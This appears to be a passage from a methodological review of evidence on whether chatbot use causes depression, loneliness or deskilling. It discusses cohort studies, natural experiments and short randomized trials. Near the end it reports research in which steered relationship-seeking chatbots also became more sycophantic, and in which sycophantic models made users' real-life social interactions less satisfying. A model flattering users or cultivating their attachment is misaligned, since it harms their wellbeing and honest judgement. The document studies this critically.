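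*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those still heavily engaged at the end reported lower well-being, which the study attributes mainly to their spending less time with other people in person. But the study measured final engagement, time with others and final well-being in the same survey, so the results would fit equally well if people became unhappy during the year, withdrew from friends and then turned to a chatbot. Engagement at the start did not directly predict later well-being after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start and engagement at the end.

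Losing 63% of the participants weakens the study further. Most had left the recruitment platform, and participants who used chatbots heavily or had higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction but acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from unobserved factors.

Evidence on teenagers is thinner still. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn of 2022. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. They conclude that excessive panic about AI dependence is unnecessary. This conclusion goes too far, because the study ended around the time ChatGPT appeared and its "AI" included voice assistants and social robots. Half a year may also be too short to detect a slow harm. Anne Maheux,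 a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data on young people suggest causation in both directions.

Repeated surveys alone cannot separate the effects of chatbot use from lasting differences between people. If some students are always more anxious and always use chatbots more, use in January will correlate with anxiety in June even if neither affects the other. Statistical models can separate these differences from changes within a person, but they need several surveys and do not always work. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys, but this kind of model failed to produce a solution. A simpler model linked support from chatbots directly to lower loneliness, but also to more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

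### Emulating a trial in adolescents

A better analysis would begin with the trial that researchers would run if they could. In target trial emulation they write out its protocol and then imitate each part with observational data. Parikh and colleagues sketch such a study to find out whether sustained chatbot use causes new depression between the ages of 13 and 17. Their sketch specifies the participants, exposure, outcome and main confounders. A full protocol would need some further choices, and it might look like this:

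1. Decide who can enter. Parikh and colleagues admit only adolescents with no previous diagnosis of depression, so that old cases do not count as new ones. Many depressed teenagers have no diagnosis, so the researchers should also screen out anyone whose symptoms are already above the cut-off. Ideally nobody would have used a chatbot regularly before, since a sample of established users leaves out those who quit. NPR reports that nearly three-quarters of children have used one by the age of 13, so recruitment might have to start several years earlier.

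2. Write the instructions that each group would receive. Parikh and colleagues would measure use over 12 months with questionnaires and phone logs. In a trial, "heavy use" would be too vague an instruction. One group might use a chatbot for at least an hour a day for a year, and the other for at most an hour a week.

3. Replace the lottery. Researchers compare adolescents who differ in chatbot use but resemble each other in whatever might affect both use and depression. Parikh and colleagues list mental health at the start, family income and status, social media use and relationships with peers.

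4. Start the clock at the same point for everyone, when a participant qualifies and begins to follow one of the instructions. Suppose researchers instead sort participants by their average use over the whole year. A girl who becomes depressed in March and then spends every evening with a chatbot would land in the heavy-use group, although her depression came first.

5. Count new cases in the same way in both groups. Parikh and colleagues use a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, the adolescent version of the PHQ-9. If 10% of light users became depressed within a year, the study would need about 3,800 adolescents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, and more if heavy and light users differed much at the start.

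6. Allow for use that changes. A boy's loneliness in April may result from his chatbot use in February and also cause his use in June. Ordinary adjustment for loneliness would remove part of the chatbot's effect, while leaving it out would allow confounding.

Epidemiologists handle the problem in the last step by giving more weight to people whose chatbot use was unusual given how lonely they were. Suppose 80% of lonely adolescents become heavy users in a given month and the other 20% are light users. Each lonely heavy user then counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people, and each lonely light user counts as 1/0.2, or five. After researchers weight adolescents who are not lonely in the same way, loneliness no longer predicts use in the weighted data, so they can compare heavy and light users without holding loneliness fixed. The method fails if almost every lonely adolescent uses chatbots heavily, because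 the few exceptions would get very large weights.

The protocol removes avoidable mistakes but cannot supply missing information. Parikh and colleagues expect it to be hard to define daily use as platforms change, and to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the activities it displaces. They also worry that adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots. An adolescent whose mood has been sinking for a month, but who still scores below the cut-off, would pass the entry screen and might already be using a chatbot more.

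### Hill's considerations and negative controls

Epidemiologists had to decide without a randomized trial whether smoking causes lung cancer. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician whose research had linked the two, described nine considerations for such decisions in *The Environment and Disease* (1965). He asked how strong the association is, whether different studies find it, whether it is specific to one disease, and whether the exposure came first. He also asked whether risk rises with dose, whether a causal explanation is plausible and fits what else is known, whether experiments support it, and whether similar exposures have similar effects. Hill did not mean these considerations as a checklist that could prove causation.

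The case that daily AI use causes depression is weak on these considerations. Smokers in Hill's day died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, while the risk ratio for depression with daily AI use is about 1.2. Perlis and colleagues found similar associations with anxiety and irritability, which could mean either that AI has broad effects or that distressed people answer several questions differently. Their survey cannot establish whether the AI use or the depression came first. The risk also does not rise at the heaviest use, which counts against causation, although less than it would for tobacco, because moderate AI use may help people. The strongest point in favour of causation is plausibility, since time with a chatbot can displace time with friends. Social media offers an analogy, but Perlis and colleagues describe the benefits of quitting it in two randomized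 trials as extremely modest.

Negative controls test for confounding more directly. Researchers repeat the analysis with an outcome that the exposure cannot have affected, or with an exposure that should have no effect. If an association still appears, something other than causation is producing it. In 2006, Jackson and colleagues examined why older people vaccinated against flu seemed so much less likely to die in winter. The vaccinated group had a 61% lower risk of death even before the flu season began. The vaccine could not have caused that, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated.

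*The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations*, a British cohort study, examined whether the shingles vaccine lowers the risk of dementia. It repeated the analysis with the flu vaccine as a comparison exposure to look for remaining confounding. Such a comparison works only if the second exposure has no effect on the outcome.

For chatbots, the obvious control outcome is depression before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If people who now use AI daily already scored a point higher on depression in 2021, chatbots cannot have caused that difference. For the student, researchers could use her writing scores from before she first had a chatbot. They could also test whether daily use of spreadsheets or online maps appears to cause depression.

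### How the drinking curve misled

Setting a limit requires a dose-response curve, and confounding can change the curve's shape as well as its height. Moderate drinking is the best-known case. For decades, cohort studies found that people who drank a little lived longer than those who drank nothing, while heavy drinkers died sooner. The curve of risk against consumption was therefore J-shaped.

Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2016) reanalysed 87 of these studies in *Do "Moderate" Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk?*. Before correction, people who drank up to about two US standard drinks a day had a 14% lower risk of death than non-drinkers. Those who drank less than one a week had a 16% lower risk, which so little alcohol is unlikely to explain. Many studies had counted former drinkers as non-drinkers, and some people stop drinking because they are ill. After correction for this and other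 weaknesses in the studies, moderate drinkers had a 3% lower risk than non-drinkers, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Counting former drinkers as non-drinkers can make moderate drinking look protective when it isn't. Suppose 10% of moderate drinkers die during a study, the same rate as among people who have never drunk, while 16% of former drinkers die. If one in three "non-drinkers" used to drink, that group's death rate is 12%, and moderate drinking appears to cut the risk of death by a sixth.

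The dispute continues. A 2024 National Academies review concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have lower mortality than people who have never drunk, though this could still reflect other differences between them. But the curve had already shaped official limits. Canada's 2011 guidelines allowed men 15 drinks a week and women 10, based on the level at which a drinker's risk of early death climbs back to that of a lifelong abstainer. In 2023 the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction described two drinks a week as low risk. Part of that reduction came from a different view of acceptable risk, but the old method also relied on the dip in the curve, without which it would have allowed no drinking at all.

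AI studies could easily repeat the mistake. Teenagers who don't use chatbots are becoming unusual, and some of them may have quit because of a problem. Zhang and colleagues assigned zero engagement to 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, just as many alcohol studies counted former drinkers as non-drinkers. They repeated the analysis without these people and got consistent results, so the choice probably did not distort their findings. A study that reports a safe or beneficial level of AI use should also repeat its analysis without former users, and should separate them from people who never started.

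### Observational estimates checked against trials

Researchers can measure the error in observational methods by applying them to effects that a randomized trial has already measured. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) did this in *Close Enough?* with 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. They set aside the randomized control groups and, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, estimated each advertisement's effect by comparing users who saw it with similar users who did not. For outcomes such as purchases, the median effect in the trials was an increase of 5%. The better of their two statistical methods gave 24%, and the other gave 64%.

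A chatbot company's logs may not be detailed enough to remove confounding. Facebook chose whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting who would respond, and adjusting for thousands of recorded traits could not remove the resulting bias. People choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, for reasons that the logs may never record. The error may be smaller than in advertising, but if it were as large, a true difference of 0.2 points on the PHQ-9 could look like the difference that Perlis and colleagues found.

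Defenders of observational research reply that better design brings its results closer to those of trials. Their standard example is hormone therapy after menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort, current users had about a third less heart disease than women who had never used it, yet a large trial found about a quarter more among women assigned to take it. Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the cohort as if it were a series of trials, comparing women who started the therapy with similar women who did not. The apparent protection almost disappeared, and the estimated risk for the first two years was 42% higher, compared with 68% in the trial. The original comparison was misleading partly because its current users included women who had already taken hormones for years without a heart attack.

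Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) tested the reply more broadly by using insurance records to emulate 32 randomized drug trials. The correlation between the observational and randomized results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design and measurements they could imitate closely, and 0.53 for the rest. They identified the closer group only after seeing the results, so the contrast is less certain. Drug studies also have advantages that chatbot studies lack, such as a recorded prescription date, a fixed dose and often a comparison drug given to similar patients.

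An experiment by Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) is closer to the homework case. They randomly assigned 445 undergraduates either to a trial of short mathematics and vocabulary lessons or to a group who could choose their lesson. After statistical adjustment, the results for students who chose their lesson were close to those from the trial. Later analysis showed that most of this correction came from measures of earlier ability and of how much students liked each subject, while age, sex and similar traits contributed little. A cohort study of chatbots and writing should therefore ask students how well they wrote before and why they chose to use a chatbot. Asking about income and ethnicity instead would help much less.

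Researchers have only begun to make this comparison for chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. This second finding is open to the same doubts as survey findings, because the researchers did not randomize the amount of use.

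Two experiments that varied people's AI use support a link with loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and the longer break slightly reduced loneliness. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness rose among French adults assigned to hold personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks. Both results point in the same direction as Folk and Dunn's finding on isolation, so that finding deserves more confidence than the one on depression. The experiments were much shorter than the cohort studies and changed different kinds of use, so they do not confirm the size of the cohort estimates.

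A company could measure the size of the bias by randomly pausing access for some consenting users and comparing the effect after a month with an estimate based on other users who quit on their own. If the observational estimate were three times the randomized one, an evaluator would have good reason to discount the estimate from a year-long cohort study that used the same methods, though the bias might well grow or shrink over the year.

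## Evidence from natural experiments

When a government blocks a chatbot overnight, users lose access for reasons unrelated to how lonely they are or how good they are at maths. Natural experiments like this avoid much of the confounding that weakens surveys. But researchers still need to estimate what would have happened to the affected people without the event.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one:

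effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose students spent an average of 8 minutes on a word problem before ChatGPT and 6 minutes afterwards. Over the same period, their time on graph problems, which they could not easily give to a chatbot, fell from 9 minutes to 8.5. Time fell by 2 minutes on word problems and by half a minute on graph problems, so ChatGPT's estimated effect is a drop of 1.5 minutes per word problem. It doesn't matter that graph problems took longer to begin with, or that a faster website sped up both.

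The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event both groups would have changed by the same amount. If, for some other reason, students were becoming half a minute faster at word problems alone, the true effect would be only 1 minute. Researchers cannot check the assumption directly, because they cannot observe the years after 2022 without ChatGPT, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the event. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more credible, but the groups could still have diverged later for a reason unrelated to the event.

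### Ten years of maths problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. They analysed 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. The affected tasks were word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot. The comparison tasks were graph problems, in which the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. One researcher labelled 100 problems by hand, and a language model that agreed with 86% of those labels labelled the rest. ALEKS added no AI tutoring during the period, so any AI help came from outside the platform.

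The equation gives the average time on each topic in each quarter of the year, on a logarithmic scale:

log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT) + error

The topic effect controls for lasting differences in difficulty. The quarter effect controls for anything that changes both kinds of problem at once, such as a weaker intake of students. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and the last count stays at zero until ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter. β is therefore how much the gap between the two kinds of problem changes per quarter after the release. For college students it was −0.0284, meaning that time spent on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters this compounds to a fall of 26.9%, since exp(11 × −0.0284) is about 0.73.

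| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

A student who learns as much in less time has gained, so spending less time is not in itself a harm. The team measured learning with a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can enter. Students usually take it unsupervised, practise on the platform and then take it again. The team analysed the questions that the platform picks at random, which are about one in 30.

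When a human proctor supervised the test, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters (95% interval 2% to 44%). A fall of that size would take students from 60% of word problems correct to about 53%. The interval runs from 46% to just under 60%, so the loss could be serious or negligible. The direction agrees with a classroom trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who had practised with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it.

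### What the checks rule out

Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from the placement test to check whether students had become quicker at word problems in general, which would also have made them quicker under supervision. Without supervision, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. With supervision it did not change (interval −3.0% to +3.1%), so any general gain in speed was probably small. Friends or homework websites could also have supplied the answers, but both existed long before the gap began to widen.

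A change in the test or the students could also have lowered scores on word problems, but it should have lowered them in unsupervised tests too. In those tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85% relative to graph problems, which is what we would expect if students used chatbots during the test.

ALEKS normally chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers, so if students began answering differently, they would also see different questions. Restricting the analysis to randomly chosen questions removes this distortion.

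The team also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times and recalculated β each time, to see how often chance alone would produce an effect as large. For learning time in high school and college, this happened in fewer than one shuffle in 1,000. For supervised test answers, it happened in 5.6% of shuffles, or 2.7% when the team shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty. Another resampling test, the wild-cluster bootstrap, did not support the learning-time result. The team argues that this test fails on data of this kind, which is plausible given how strongly the other tests agree.

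The learning-time data fail the check for parallel trends. Before ChatGPT, college students were already slowing by about 0.7% per quarter on word problems relative to graph problems, and high school students by about 0.5%. The later change went in the opposite direction, so adjusting for this drift raises the estimated falls to 35.8% and 37.0%. But that adjustment assumes the drift would have continued for almost three more years, and the paper notes that it looks partly cyclical. If a downturn was due anyway, the original estimates are too large. The supervised test data pass the check, and the paper bases its main causal claims on them.

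### What remains open

The supervised test result rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. This small sample explains the wide interval and weakens the check for parallel trends, which could easily have missed a modest decline that began before ChatGPT.

The equation assumes that the effect grows by the same amount every quarter. Rismanchian and colleagues also tried three other shapes for the effect over time. For the test answers, a sudden drop followed by a flat line gives a multiplier of 0.82, with an interval that just includes no effect. An S-shaped curve gives 0.74. All the shapes fit about equally well, so the data cannot show whether the loss stopped growing in 2023 or is still growing. For college learning time, the estimates range from a 10% to a 42% fall. The curve with the 42% fall fits best, but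 it implies that ChatGPT at first made students slower on word problems, which Rismanchian and colleagues attribute to the earlier drift. Some of the later acceleration could also be real, because chatbots became much better at maths.

Comparing word problems with graph problems leaves another explanation open, because word problems require more reading. If students whose schooling was disrupted by the pandemic read less well, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while chatbots could still raise their unsupervised scores. No single cause other than AI use easily explains the reversal, but poor reading combined with cheating on the test would explain it without any loss of learning from AI. The team repeated its analysis without the pandemic quarters, but the remaining data still include students who lived through them. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether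 the loss is greater on wordier problems.

Other weaknesses would make the estimate too small. Newer models can read images and operate a browser, so some students may now use AI for graph problems too. If chatbots weakened students' maths in general, scores on graph problems would also fall, and the quarter effect would absorb the shared loss.

The study also did not observe anyone using AI. The learning times and the test answers come from different groups of students, so the study cannot show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed.

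Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company could benefit from greater demand for supervised tests and for problems that chatbots cannot easily solve. However, the findings suggest that ALEKS credits some students with knowledge they lack, which reflects poorly on the product. The company offers anonymized data on request, and an independent reanalysis would be more useful than speculation about motives. For now, the fall in unsupervised study time is well supported. A loss of learning is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

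### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Two research teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared Italian developers with those in other European countries.

The first results appeared within three weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 developers and found that Italians became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, after which their output recovered. But releases are rare, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The effect appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation.

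*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced it, covered more than 36,000 developers for four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's errors had been holding beginners back, but concede that ChatGPT may just have distracted them.

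*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for beginners. The study followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ban, output in Italy fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among novices, with no significant change among more experienced developers. Italian developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that estimate is less certain.

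The four-day window cannot fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues point out that four days is too short to capture the cycle of designing, writing and testing software, but their own weekly estimates show the largest fall, about 8%, in the first week of the ban, which includes the same four working days. The studies also measured output differently, with Kreitmeir and Raschky recording whether a developer produced anything on a given day and Bonabi and colleagues counting contributions. One study classed developers as less experienced if they had opened their accounts since 2017, the other if their accounts were among the newest quarter. France was the only comparison country the studies shared. If choices like these can reverse the result, the ban offers no reliable evidence on whether ChatGPT helped or hindered beginners.

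Evasion of the ban made the comparison less clear. Within days, searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, as did use of Tor, an anonymity network. A developer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still counts as banned. If the ban lowered output by 12% among users who obeyed it, and half of users evaded it without losing output, the measured effect would be 6%. Both teams therefore argue that evasion makes their estimates too small. But Kreitmeir and Raschky had earlier suggested that developers lost output because they spent time getting around the ban, which would make the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT too large. Experienced developers may also find evasion easier, so a difference between novices and experts could partly reflect who kept access.

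Bonabi and colleagues expected little VPN use in the first week of the ban, so they repeated their analysis using only that week and got similar results. But VPN searches jumped early, which makes this check less reassuring. The teams also disagree about which alternatives to ChatGPT were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. Neither team measured how much anyone used ChatGPT before or during the ban.

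Even a perfect ban would not reveal deskilling by itself. If programmers produce less after losing a chatbot, they may have lost skills, or the chatbot may simply have been useful. A baseline from before they first used the chatbot would help distinguish these explanations.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors' records sometimes provide that baseline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

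The share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so such a large loss of skill in three months would be surprising.

The study had no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall in adenoma detection, but the team had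 no data on how long doctors spent looking, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest detection rate before AI, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high rate tends to fall towards the average even if nothing changes, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The results with AI make it more plausible that the patients changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the earlier 28.4%. A randomized trial had found that this system raises detection by about 20% in relative terms, so doctors with undiminished skills would find adenomas in roughly 21% of the later patients without AI (25.3% divided by 1.2). The actual rate was 22.4%, so on this calculation deskilling is not needed to explain the fall. The calculation fails if such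 trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that they may, because doctors in them also alternate between working with and without AI and may do worse without it.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that unaided adenoma detection fell but call the change skill reallocation. They argue that doctors may search each frame less closely because the AI is also searching it, and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But finding adenomas unaided is one of those skills, so calling a real fall reallocation does not make it harmless. A better reason for calm is that the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

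*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The review lists time trends, season and changes in patients as other possible explanations for that study's result.

A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference easily explained by chance. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, their rates before and after the AI period did not differ significantly.

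The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their result also does not rule out harm, because the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. Their study had no comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors may have improved with practice, which could hide a loss.

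Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also welcomes this result. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of training from differences in talent. The case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. Researchers could improve on all these studies by comparing centres that introduce AI with centres that have not yet done so.

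### Outages, product changes and age restrictions

Users cannot predict or choose when a chatbot outage will happen. If a chatbot fails on the evening before an essay is due, researchers can measure reliance by checking whether students who normally rely on it submit less work than usual, compared with students who rarely use it. But an outage lasts only hours, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether three years of use weakened students' writing, or whether the skill returns after they stop using the chatbot.

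Companies also retire models and change how the models behave. If an update made a companion chatbot less warm, researchers could compare loneliness among its users with loneliness among users of a rival that had not changed. Such a study could support a limit on product behaviour, because the update changes the behaviour itself. But the effect of removing a feature may not be the reverse of the effect of using it. The grief of Replika's users, for instance, does not show that the feature they lost had been good for them, or that people who never had it would be lonelier.

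Age restrictions let researchers compare people just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose a companion app bars everyone under 18. People who are just over 18 when the rule begins keep their access, while those a few months younger lose it until their birthday. The two groups should otherwise be similar, although many people also leave school or home at about that age. The comparison reveals little about 13-year-olds, and it covers only a few months of lost access, which may be too short to detect a slow harm. False birth dates would also weaken the comparison, as VPNs did for the Italian ban.

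A staggered release is more promising for slow harms. If a company introduces a homework assistant in some school districts a year or two before others, researchers can compare the two groups throughout the delay. Districts that ask for it early may differ from the rest, so the company should choose the order for reasons unrelated to students' results.

Analysing a staggered release is tricky when the harm keeps growing. Suppose the assistant lowers writing scores by one point a year, and district A gets it in 2027 and district B in 2029. During 2029 both districts lose a point, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison for B would find no effect. Standard regressions can include such comparisons in ways that are easy to miss. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each district only with districts that do not yet have the assistant.

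### Availability and hours of use

Most of these designs estimate the effect of making AI available. The ALEKS result, for instance, averages over students who never used a chatbot and students who used one for every problem. A school deciding whether to allow chatbots at all may want this average, which includes effects that spread between classmates. But a school that wants to cap use needs to know the effect of each added hour of use.

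If researchers also measure use, they can sometimes convert one estimate into the other:

effect per hour = change in outcome ÷ change in hours of use

Suppose a staggered release lowers unaided writing scores by 2 points on average and raises chatbot use by 4 hours a week. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimated loss of half a point per weekly hour. The same calculation can also allow for evasion of a ban, because evasion reduces the measured change in use as well as the measured effect. But it assumes that the release affects scores only through each student's own use. If teachers respond by setting fewer essays, the estimate wrongly includes the effect of lost practice. The estimate also applies only to students whose use changed because of the release, and they may differ from students who already used chatbots heavily.

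Researchers also cannot determine the shape of the dose-response curve from a single event. In the example, every student might use the chatbot for 4 hours a week and lose 2 points, or a fifth of students might use it for 20 hours and lose 10 points each while the rest do not use it at all. Both cases give the same averages and a loss of half a point per hour. A cap of 6 hours a week would do nothing in the first case but might prevent most of the harm in the second. Researchers need records of individual use to tell the cases apart. To trace the curve, they also need events that change use by different amounts, such as caps of 2, 6 and 12 hours in otherwise similar schools.

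## What short randomized trials can and cannot supply

Researchers cannot ethically expose teenagers to a suspected harm for years, but they can randomize parts of the exposure for a few weeks. They can vary how a chatbot behaves, have people use it briefly, or pay users to stop for a while. Randomization removes confounding from the estimate of the short-term effect. An evaluator setting a limit on a slow harm also has to know how that effect develops over the following years.

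### Varying a chatbot's warmth

Users may become attached to a chatbot that jokes, claims to have feelings and talks about itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this behaviour like the dose of a drug. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a language model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it, and applied it to an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. At a strength of +1 the model was warm and personal, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

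Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo the instruction by asking for a different style. When the team simulated such requests, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The team recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each of them to one of five strengths between −1 and +1. It also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They could end a conversation and alert the researchers with a "Report Harm" button, which they used only for technical problems.

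At the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models (those with positive strengths) 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown to like the others. Participants also rated their separation distress each week, meaning how sad they felt that their conversations were over for the week. Users of relationship-seeking models scored 6.04 points higher on average, and their distress grew faster. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the way dependence can develop, when people want something more while enjoying it less. However, distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may not have been rising steadily.

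Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, possibly because people found the model too warm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of 0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment, but making an extremely warm model a little cooler might also increase it, which makes it harder to set a limit on this behaviour.

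The team also found that 23% of participants liked the model less over time but felt sadder about parting from it. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. They call this figure the "number needed to harm", which is too strong a name because their main analysis counts even a tiny fall in liking combined with a tiny rise in sadness.

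Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no discernible effect on psychosocial health. The difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). But participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

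The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The sycophancy score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, examined sycophancy itself in five studies with 3,075 participants. Over three weeks, users of a sycophantic model became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. A rule that made chatbots less friendly but no less flattering might therefore achieve little.

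Everyone in the four-week trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people had a single session with the model. They did not assign people to the two studies at random, so differences between the results may have causes other than the amount of use. People in the four-week trial also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship straight after their last conversation, while those in the second study did so about a month after their only session. Relationship-seeking models raised this rating by 5.83 points in the first study and had no significant effect in the second. One session may be too little to have an effect, or its effect may have faded within a month. If such effects fade that quickly, years of use may do much less damage than adding up the effects of each session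 would suggest.

### When participants choose their own dose

Kirk and colleagues kept the length of conversations nearly constant. In their four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants decided how long to talk. They were asked to talk for at least five minutes a day, and their individual daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

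Participants who talked longer fared worse. Adjusting for their starting scores does not remove the confounding, because an event during the month, such as a close friend moving away, could have made them both lonelier and keener to talk.

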